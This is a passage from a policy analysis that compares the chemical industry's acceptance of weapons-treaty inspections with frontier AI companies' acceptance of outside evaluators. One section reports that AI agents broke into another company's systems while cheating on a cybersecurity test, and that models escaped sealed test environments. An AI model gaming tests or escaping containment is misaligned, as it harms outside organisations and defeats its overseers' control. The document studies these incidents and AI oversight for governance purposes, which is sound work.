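The CMA's arguments in 1997 were mostly about trade. Its president, Fred Webber, wrote to senators that the chemical industry was the country's largest exporter, with $60 billion in foreign sales, and stood to lose hundreds of millions if the United States stayed out of the treaty (letter in the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Business backs the CWC*). The CMA estimated the loss at up to $600 million a year, which was only 1 per cent of those exports but almost five times the value of the entire binary offer. Supporters of the treaty also feared lasting damage if foreign customers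 came to see American companies as unreliable suppliers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Main Positions and Issues*.

The threat of lost exports explains the strength of the industry's final campaign for the treaty, but little of what it did earlier. The industry campaigned hardest in the months before the treaty's trade restrictions were due to begin, when the losses were closest. But when the association first supported a ban in 1978, negotiators had not agreed even the outline of a treaty, so no company could have been worrying about penalties for staying outside it.

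### A treaty that was coming anyway

A company that expects new rules has good reason to help write them. Bhopal and the Iran–Iraq war had made stricter controls on chemicals more likely, and the trade associations began dealing regularly with the negotiators once there was a draft to influence. Later, the treaty's fixed starting date of April 1997 must have put pressure on companies as well as the White House.

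However, a treaty did not look inevitable when the industry changed its mind. The Soviet Union was still resisting compulsory inspections, and in 1981 the American government was trying to buy nerve agent ingredients. Executives who refused to supply the Army that year were not adapting to a widely expected ban.

A company that expects a treaty may either help to make the rules workable or try to make them harmless. The chemical associations mostly helped to make them workable.

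### The same rules for competitors

Federal workplace safety and environmental agencies already inspected many American plants. The CMA executive who spoke in March 1997 said the treaty would raise other countries to the standards American companies already met. This is a common business argument, since a company that has already paid for compliance gains when its competitors have to pay too.

Without a treaty, chemical companies faced a growing set of national controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient*, American investigators brought charges in 1989 over the sale of a poison gas ingredient, and the case suggested that American firms might have supplied Iran and Iraq. Congress was considering sanctions against foreign companies that helped chemical weapons programmes. The Commerce Department then barred American firms from selling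 weapons ingredients to Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, while Washington was still pressing other industrial countries to do the same. American exporters could therefore lose customers to foreign competitors that were free to sell.

The industry's joint pledge at Canberra fits this explanation, because the manufacturers who made it were competitors and would all be subject to the same treaty. But equal treatment is seldom enough to make companies want a new rule. It removes one objection to the cost, and companies must still find that cost bearable. Equal treatment also has no obvious connection to the refusals of 1981 and 1990.

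### Inspections that companies could bear

If cost and secrecy decided the matter, companies would have waited to see how inspections worked before cooperating. The CMA did test them, and by 1997 it could point to seven full trial inspections and practice runs of the record-keeping, none of which had shown a heavy burden. Supporters thought compliance would cost less than the existing federal safety and environmental inspections.

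The industry associations had always asked for their secrets to be protected, and they got that protection through managed access and other rules. The ICCA therefore overstated the industry's position when it later said that the global industry gave the treaty "full and unconditional support" throughout. Nobody knows whether the associations would have supported a treaty that let inspectors copy their process recipes.

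However, the CMA supported a ban before anyone had designed these safeguards. The rules were also cheap to follow partly because the industry had helped write them, so their low cost was a result of cooperation as well as a reason for it. Companies probably came to the talks for other reasons and stayed because they got terms they could accept.

Some executives were still unsure about the treaty's terms late in the negotiations. In March 1992, six months before negotiators adopted the text, Monsanto vice president Will Carpenter wrote to the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson that even aspirin would qualify as a toxic chemical under the treaty's definition. He warned that if a national authority demanded a list of all such chemicals, it could create a "bureaucratic nightmare".

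### Moral conviction

In the same letter, Carpenter (1992) said that society would be better off with a treaty that was flawed on this point than with none. He also wanted verification good enough to deter "those who would do evil" by the risk of detection. An executive who cared only about costs would have preferred weak verification. The letter is better evidence of conviction than a press release because it was private. However, Carpenter was writing to a well-known campaigner against chemical weapons and may have chosen his words to suit that reader.

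Mobay's spokesman told Time in 1990 that it was "not ethical" to get involved in things that could end up in chemical weapons. The company said its policy was about a year and a half old. That would date it to the autumn of 1988, before the scandal over the Libyan plant at Rabta became public, so it was probably not a hurried response to the scandal. Occidental would not say when its own policy began, or whether it came from its chairman, Armand Hammer, who had long campaigned for better relations with Moscow.

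It is hard to tell whether the two companies acted out of conviction, because the sale they gave up was insignificant, though standing up to the Pentagon and risking a legal order took some courage. Twenty years earlier, chemical companies had the same opportunity to object but made defoliants and napalm. Either executives had since become more scrupulous, or the public had become less forgiving, or both.

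Some companies may also have cooperated out of conviction. Winzoski's 2007 doctoral thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, concluded that companies involved in defence can pursue "more enlightened ends" than their financial interests. Her 2011 article puts much more weight on image and long-run profit. The two views are compatible if some executives sincerely wanted a ban and could persuade their boards because it was also good for business.

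### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In January 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and challenge inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

This case is useful because both treaties involved some of the same companies. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of American drug companies, urged the Senate to ratify the CWC. So did the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which represented more than 650 companies and affiliated organisations. The biotechnology firms gave up little by supporting ratification, because the CWC mostly exempted them. Drug makers had more at stake because they make most medicines chemically, and plants that do so can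 count as OCPFs.

PhRMA took a very different position on biological inspections. In September 1997, five months after the Senate approved the CWC, its representatives met White House security staff and insisted that the government protect the industry's commercial interests in the talks. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, reports that the association supported a less intrusive system without random visits to declared sites. It also wanted challenge inspections to require approval from three-quarters of a governing council, whereas under the CWC they go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop them.

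The technology explains part of this difference. A chemical manufacturer can show inspectors that its raw materials match its output without revealing its process temperatures or customers. But a biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be a microbe, and anyone who takes a living sample could grow more of it. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper by arms control scientists Rosenberg and Wheelis and PhRMA official Woollett, says Congress recognised in 1999 that a single bacterial strain can represent a large part of a company's investment.

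Inspectors would also learn less. A few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria can make an effective weapon, and Tucker estimated that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. A mass balance that works for tonnes of thiodiglycol would not detect such small quantities. A vaccine maker may lawfully produce a large quantity of botulinum toxin and make it harmless only near the end of the process, so finding the toxin would not prove that the site was making weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe which suggests that arms control is harder where weapons work resembles civilian work and takes place within the same industry, as is the case here.

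In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement between Russia, the United States and Britain. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, and the industry became warier of international inspections. The CMA's members, by contrast, had rehearsed inspections with officials they knew.

### How much was the governments' fault?

Governments bear most of the responsibility for the failure. For the first three years, the American delegation had no agreed position because government agencies were deadlocked. The departments of Defence, Energy and Commerce wanted limited inspections, partly to protect military sites and research on defences against biological weapons, while the National Security Council wanted stronger ones. Tucker reports that senior officials reached a compromise only in January 1998, during a confrontation with Iraq over its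 weapons. Many in the Pentagon still believed that verifying the ban was impossible.

By 2001 the industry had gotten much of what it wanted. The final draft exempted most drug plants from declaration, allowed no sampling on ordinary visits, and let the host country control inspectors' access. That summer, Rosenberg wrote in *Allergic Reaction* that the draft was less intrusive than the CWC and that the American trade associations were avoiding taking a position. The United States still rejected the draft. If commercial secrets had been the main obstacle, these concessions should have made more difference.

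Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who campaigned for the protocol and was one of the scientists behind the joint paper with PhRMA, accuses American officials of encouraging companies to complain and then using the complaints to hide their own objections. That is hard to verify, but the official objections went well beyond trade secrets. The Arms Control Association reported that the American envoy said the draft would not sufficiently protect biodefence programmes and would let a country hide weapons work in sites it did not have to declare, and that he attacked other countries for trying to weaken export controls.

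Other governments also made agreement difficult. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran demanded an end to all export control arrangements, and Russia wanted to define the banned types and quantities of biological agents, which would have narrowed the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Weapons* (2001), published the day before the American rejection, described disputes between the United States and both its Western allies and developing countries. Winzoski's thesis concludes that the drug and biotechnology industry played only a minor role in the decision. The industry's objections did help weaken the draft, and that weakness gave opponents another reason to reject it.

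### What the comparison shows about motives

| Possible reason to cooperate | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol | Helps explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged image | Strong for chemical companies | Weaker for drug companies | Partly |
| Little money in weapons | Yes | Yes; the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 | No |
| Lost exports for those outside | Yes, through binding trade restrictions | No; the draft had only guidelines on exports | Yes |
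| Agreement coming anyway | Yes, with a fixed date by late 1996 | No; the talks needed consensus | Yes |
| Same rules for competitors | Yes | Yes, in countries that ratified | No |
| Secrets safe from inspectors | Mostly | Much less certain | Yes |
| Moral objection to the weapons | Some evidence | No sign that companies favoured the weapons | No |

PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, supported the CWC even though the treaty could bring inspectors to its members' plants and drug companies had no link to Agent Orange to overcome. This suggests that an industry doesn't need a bad image to cooperate. A bad reputation may give an industry a reason to start, but industries without one will also accept inspections if the terms are tolerable.

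Three of the differences in the table would favor the same outcome, and two treaties are too few to separate their effects. Rosenberg reports that European drug and biotechnology firms, many of them parts of the same multinationals as the American ones, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. Other countries also told the negotiators about 12 trial visits, and concluded from all of them that inspectors could protect confidential information. The United States submitted no official reports of any trial visits. If this is right, companies with the same kinds of secrets behaved differently depending on what their own government wanted. However, European firms risked less by supporting an agreement that Washington was likely to weaken, and nobody ever tested their support with real inspections.

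### The conditions, ranked

This ranking orders the conditions that lead an industry to accept outside inspection, from strongest evidence to weakest. Getting an industry to accept inspection is harder than getting it to promise not to make weapons.

1. **Inspectors can check compliance without learning the company's main secrets (well supported).** Chemical companies asked for this throughout the talks, and PhRMA resisted when it doubted that biological inspections could provide it.
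2. **The banned activity earns the industry very little (well supported).** The figures are clear, but they show only that giving up weapons was cheap. No company in this history gave up a major source of income.
3. **Staying outside the agreement costs sales (plausible).** The CMA said so repeatedly and campaigned accordingly, though it was choosing arguments that would persuade senators.
4. **The industry's own government wants the agreement and prepares companies for it (plausible).** The trial inspections and the contrast between American and European drug companies both suggest this. Much of the evidence on the European companies comes from an advocate of the protocol.
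5. **The industry has a bad reputation that affects all its members (plausible).** This is the best explanation for the turn against weapons work, but drug companies supported the CWC without it.
6. **Companies expect binding rules whatever they do (plausible).** The expectation brings them to the negotiations, where they may either improve the rules or weaken them.
7. **Competitors face the same rules (plausible as a requirement, weak as a motive).** Companies would probably have fought a treaty that burdened only them, but equal rules did not win over the American drug industry.
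8. **Executives think the activity is wrong (weak).** Some clearly did, and they may have made a difference inside their companies. But none of them had to choose between that belief and a large amount of money.

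## Do AI companies have the same reasons to cooperate?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have some of the reasons that led chemical companies to accept inspectors. The AI companies' reputation has suffered, new laws are possible, and some of their leaders describe the technology as dangerous. But limits on AI would affect their main product, whereas chemical companies gave up weapons work that earned them almost nothing. AI companies also lose no foreign customers by refusing outside inspection, while American chemical exporters faced trade restrictions if the United States stayed out of the CWC.

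In December 2026 the two industries compared as follows:

| Condition | Chemical companies | Frontier AI companies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged image | Bhopal, Agent Orange, Love Canal | Break-ins by AI agents, a state lawsuit | Present |
| Little revenue at stake | Weapons were a tiny part of sales | Limits would affect the main product, though inspection alone might not | Absent for limits, partly present for inspection |
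| Market access | Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty | No trade penalty for refusing evaluators | Absent |
| Binding rules expected | A treaty with a fixed starting date by late 1996 | State laws and draft federal bills, but a president opposed to constraints | Partly present |
| Government support | Officials rehearsed inspections with companies | The White House backs voluntary checks that companies arrange | Partly present |
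| Equal rules for competitors | One treaty for all members | Shared promises, but separate terms at each company | Partly present |
| Secrets safe from inspectors | Mostly | Companies and evaluators still disagree | Partly present |
| Conviction | Some evidence, never tested by a large loss | Some costly decisions, but also an abandoned promise to pause | Partly present |

### What the companies have agreed to

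On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator would check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee would receive the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method.

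The companies set dates later, at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

On paper, the accord has stricter checks than Responsible Care had at first. It included outside auditors from the start, while the American chemical programme took 13 years to require outside certification of its members. But Responsible Care was a condition of belonging to a trade association that could expel a company, whereas the accord has no membership that a company could lose by ignoring it.

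Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than this earlier in September. They said they would admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged papers or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

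Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will study different subjects on different terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to evade human control. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

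Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can report which of its requests OpenAI refused.

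This is less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

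In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. The closest parallel in the chemical case is the trial inspections of 1989, when companies also controlled much of what visitors could see. But officials ran those trials to test rules that governments intended to make binding. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying out rules that they wrote themselves or negotiated with their evaluators, and either company could end the arrangement.

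### Were the 2026 break-ins the AI industry's Bhopal?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed and had entered outside organisations' systems. More admissions followed, including one about an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

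The incidents have had some of the same effects as Bhopal. Altman made his pledge about two months after the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, is investigating the whole industry, not just the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) refers to "plummeting approval" of OpenAI's technology, though it gives no poll figures. A company in this position has good reason to show that outsiders are watching it.

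But nobody is known to have died in these break-ins, while the leak at Bhopal killed thousands. A stolen password or a damaged server is also harder for the public to picture than a cloud of poison gas over a city. Pressure from the break-ins may therefore fade sooner, unless there are more of them or a worse one.

AI companies also differ from chemical companies in their responsibility for incidents. Union Carbide's competitors could say that they had run their own plants safely and were suffering for someone else's accident. In 2026 two of the leading AI companies had incidents of their own, which makes it harder for either to say the same and may strengthen their interest in rules for the whole industry. Companies without a public incident could reasonably try to distance themselves from OpenAI instead.

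Outside evaluation began before the July 2026 incidents. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Responsible Care also began as an optional policy before Bhopal, and the disaster led the Canadian association to make it compulsory for members. The 2026 incidents have led two companies to give evaluators deeper access, but no industry body has made that access compulsory.

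Researchers could use share prices to measure whether one AI company's accident hurts the others, as Barnett and King did for chemical companies, but they would need companies that depend mainly on AI. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices would be a less clear measure. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which may make a better test possible.

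### Giving up a sideline or limiting the main product

When Mobay refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas in 1990, it gave up an order for less than 1 per cent of its capacity to make that chemical. AI companies face a similar choice when users ask for help with weapons, and they have mostly refused too. Anthropic, for example, advertised for a policy manager whose work includes preventing its models from helping someone make a nerve agent. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertised a very similar job. Few customers are likely to pay for that kind of help, so a company loses little by refusing it, although its filters also block some questions from lawful chemists and biologists by mistake.

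Other dangers are much harder to separate from the product. A model that can find and repair a weakness in a customer's software has most of the skills it needs to break into someone else's. A model that can work for hours without supervision is more useful to a business but can also do more damage before anyone notices. Limiting these abilities would leave the companies with less to sell.

AI companies also have expensive plans to pay for. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's critics point to its deals for $500 billion of computing power. Chemical manufacturers also had large investments, but the treaty did not require them to make fewer pesticides or plastics.

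A government restriction can suddenly interrupt an AI company's sales, whereas no chemical company had to withdraw a leading product because its government joined the CWC. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the US government issued an order over the risk of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, according to Crosman's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (2026). By 1 July, the company was restoring Fable 5 with more safeguards, including one that passes some requests to a different model, according to Crosman's *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (2026).

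Rivalry between states also makes cooperation harder for AI companies. By the 1990s the American armed forces supported a ban on chemical weapons, and Moscow had accepted inspections. But governments now want more powerful AI, for their economies as well as their armies. When the White House released the accord, it said America was "once again pushing the technological frontier forward" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). An AI company that accepts limits may therefore fall behind foreign competitors as well as domestic ones, and it can tell its government that the country will fall behind too.

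A good reply to this argument is that inspection need not restrict sales. Chemical companies had to show OPCW inspectors what they were making, but they did not have to make less of it. Similarly, METR can examine Anthropic's training methods while Anthropic continues to sell its models. AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to make the technology safer without slowing it down. On this view, the right comparison for an embedded evaluator is a routine inspection, and the small value of weapons contracts is irrelevant.

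The reply is convincing if evaluators only observe and publish, but weaker if their findings have consequences. A chemical inspector looks for a prohibited activity that the plant can stop without giving up its lawful business, whereas an AI evaluator may conclude that the product itself is unsafe. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal law would let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement in which the company's head of federal affairs explains this. Under such a law, a company that let an evaluator in would be risking its revenue after all.

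AI companies could thus accept inspection for much the same reasons as chemical companies did, and still resist any rule that lets an inspector's report stop a release. The evaluations that burden companies least are also the least able to prevent harm. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

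### No penalty for staying outside

American chemical companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the CWC. AI companies face no similar loss of sales. A developer that never signed the White House accord can sell to the same customers as one that did, and no country has promised to buy only from companies with embedded evaluators.

California and the European Union require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing risks, and New York will add similar duties in 2027. These laws give companies that want to operate in these large markets a reason to write a plan. No inspection system exists for AI, so the laws do not penalize countries for failing to join one.

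An AI company can also refuse testing by a foreign government. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). That same month, it promised to open its offices to evaluators it chooses. A British chemical company has no such choice when the OPCW selects its plant for inspection.

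Large customers could create some of this missing pressure. A bank or a hospital could refuse to use a model that no outsider had examined, much as big chemical companies may have pushed their suppliers into Responsible Care. That would reward cooperation without a treaty, but only among companies whose customers required outside examination.

### Laws that may or may not come

AI companies have stronger reasons to expect regulation than they did a few years ago. State laws are already in force, and members of Congress are considering federal ones. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The government's June 2026 order may also have made companies more willing to accept a statute, since a known procedure is easier to plan for than a sudden order to withdraw a product.

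OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Anthropic has been promoting its own framework for a federal law for months. These requests resemble the ACC's campaign for a federal chemical security programme, which would have made its members' competitors pay costs that the members had already accepted.

A company can also ask for a federal law to escape stricter state ones. Anthropic's draft would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company wanted any override to be narrow, in exchange for a national standard that was stronger overall. He said states would keep their laws on whistleblowers, child protection and liability. Mowshowitz thinks the draft fell well short of that standard and was not clearly better than passing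 nothing. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language, so the leaked text may not be its final position. Like chemical companies, AI companies have a reason to help write a law they expect to pass, and outsiders have to read the draft to see whether the companies are improving or weakening it.

President Trump has made a demanding law less likely. On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He also praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that doubts Congress will act can make modest promises and wait.

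Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, after his meeting with the companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and officials agreed the December timetable with them. This is a form of government support, which seems to have mattered for the chemical industry. But American officials in the 1980s prepared chemical companies for inspectors who would answer to an international body, while the present administration is encouraging AI companies to hire their own inspectors.

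### Would competitors face the same rules?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped one of its best-known safety promises, which was to pause development if it could not show that it had adequate safeguards before its models reached certain levels of ability. In its new Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic replaced this promise with public goals that it does not treat as binding. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

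Chemical companies had the same worry about their competitors, and the treaty addressed it by giving every member state the same duties. Sofi cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which concluded that Anthropic should push for stronger regulation "according to its own logic". Anthropic later supported a federal law, which partly does this, and critics will judge that support by the law's contents.

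The CWC binds both American and Chinese manufacturers, but even a good American law would not bind AI developers in China. American companies also disagree about whether they need to move more slowly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed the accord as a "significant positive step". Two weeks earlier, he had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Competitors cannot plan around a delay that a company has not promised to repeat, though the company may sincerely believe that it can decide for itself when to wait.

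The accord gives its six signatories the same broad duties, and they have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. For now, the details differ between companies and even between evaluators. If evaluators found OpenAI's safeguards sound after six weeks of restricted access, that would not mean the same as finding Anthropic's sound after months of wider access. Customers and governments would have trouble comparing the two findings, and a company that gave evaluators more freedom might look worse only because they found more problems.

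### Secrets that are also evidence

Chemical companies could conceal customer names and process settings and still prove that their raw materials matched their output. AI companies have not found an equally clean way to separate trade secrets from evidence. A person familiar with past disputes told Reuters that information a company regards as a trade secret can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Reuters report in The Indian Express).

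The clearest example is METR's first embedded assessment, which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models do much of its research might improve them faster than anyone can check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

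OPCW inspectors also keep most of what they learn confidential, and few people object, but the inspectors report to an organisation with the legal authority to demand an explanation from a state. METR has no such organisation to report to, so it depends on publication, and each redaction makes it harder to hold Anthropic to account. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful check, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

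The companies had wanted more control than they got. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one source, and a week later Anthropic announced that METR could publish without its approval. The shift began before Reuters made the negotiations public, so the Reuters report did not start it.

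AI companies also worry that evaluators could leak their secrets. Ideas raised in the talks included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two competing companies at the same time. The OPCW sends the same inspectors to competing firms and relies on secrecy agreements. If AI companies insist on separate evaluators, they may protect their secrets better, but fewer people will be able to compare one company's practices with another's.

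Another problem is that some evaluators have business ties to the AI companies they examine. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with an AI company should do this work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. Transluce is accepting only computing power, equipment and office space from OpenAI. OPCW inspectors do not have this problem, because member states pay for them and the inspected company has no say in who employs them.

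### Have beliefs cost the companies anything?

The chemical executives who thought chemical weapons were wrong never had to give up much money for that belief. AI companies have faced somewhat harder choices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the first government measures on AI were at least a year behind the technology's progress, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might be close. When critics later questioned his sincerity, he listed decisions that had cost the company something, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of these decisions.

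Nathan Calvin, one of those critics, had his own list, which included the abandoned promise to pause, the company's heavy spending on using AI to speed up its research, and a remark after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". People who hold that view can fully believe in the danger and still race, because in their view falling behind would leave the technology to less careful people. This belief may make a company welcome inspectors, but it is a poor reason to expect the company to slow down alone.

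In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies took a stronger position by signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). This is a modest request, because having the option to pause does not commit anyone to pausing. In a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the letter, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

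An employee's signature does not commit their employer. In September, the leaders of some frontier companies began talking about pacing, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Evaluators are the part of the plan that companies can introduce without agreeing to slow down. No company has yet had to choose between the later steps and a major release.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the chemical associations

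The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI companies have to a trade association for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It supports safety research and helps its members agree on good practice. Members must develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety.

| | CMA | ICCA | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
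| Members | 180 companies in 1993, with over 90 per cent of US production capacity | Chemical industry associations | Six large technology and AI companies |
| Rules | Responsible Care, compulsory for members from 1989 | Oversees Responsible Care, while national associations set the details | Shared good practice, with no equivalent compulsory code |
| Outside checks | Compulsory certification from 2002, under its later name, the ACC | Depend on the national association | No public system of certification |
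| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the programme's first decade | No direct power over companies | No published procedure for punishing a member |

The Forum's small size should make cooperation easier. If a $1 million safety measure is worth $5 million to the whole industry, one of six equal companies would receive about $833,000 of the benefit, compared with $50,000 for one of 100. The larger share nearly covers the cost, so a little pressure from the other five might be enough to get a company to adopt the measure. But the six companies also compete fiercely for customers and researchers, and each may value a few months' lead far more than a shared reputation.

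The Forum's membership is also incomplete. Four of its six members signed the White House accord, along with two non-members, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories have promised to set standards together too, so two overlapping groups of companies may do similar work. Many small competitors didn't belong to the CMA, but no other American association represented companies with a share of production close to that of the CMA's members.

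Competition law limits what an industry group can do. Rival companies can usually agree on how to test a product for safety. An agreement to delay their products would look much more like a cartel, and they would probably want the government's permission first. The chemical associations did not have this problem, because their members had to open their plants to inspectors under the treaty, which had no effect on how fast they brought out new pesticides.

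The Forum could still follow the CMA's 1989 example and require every member to give evaluators at least the access that METR has at Anthropic. It could also publish the names of companies that refuse. OpenAI would then have to improve its terms or explain to its competitors why it should not. xAI and the Chinese developers would remain outside, and only governments could bring them in.

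## Could AI companies be inspected as chemical plants are?

Inspectors could check AI companies in some of the ways they check chemical plants. Governments could require companies to declare their large data centres and the models they train there, and inspectors could compare the two, much as they compare a chemical plant's raw materials with its output. Deciding which models to inspect is harder, because a threshold based on computing power goes out of date within a few years. No international body has the authority to inspect AI companies. The European Commission has had legal powers over these companies since August 2026 but has so far used those powers only to request information.

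### What a company would declare

An AI model is software, but training a frontier model takes an industrial installation. A cluster of thousands of specialised chips adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Daley points out that such a cluster needs a lot of power, cooling and networking equipment, and that its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. This makes the cluster easier to find than a small nerve agent laboratory.

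Daley describes an agreement that would require the United States and China to announce any training run above a set amount of computing before it began. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Most of this resembles the CWC, but the CWC lets a state report a plant's production after the year has ended. For AI, a report after training might come too late, because anyone who holds a finished model can copy it.

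| Element | Chemical plant | AI company | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Address, plants and production capacity | Data centre, number and type of chips, power supply | The same chips do many kinds of work |
| Activity | Tonnes produced, processed or consumed | Training runs and the computing each one uses | A developer can split a run between sites |
| Product | Scheduled chemical, or range of output | Model, and who can use it | One model has harmless and dangerous uses |
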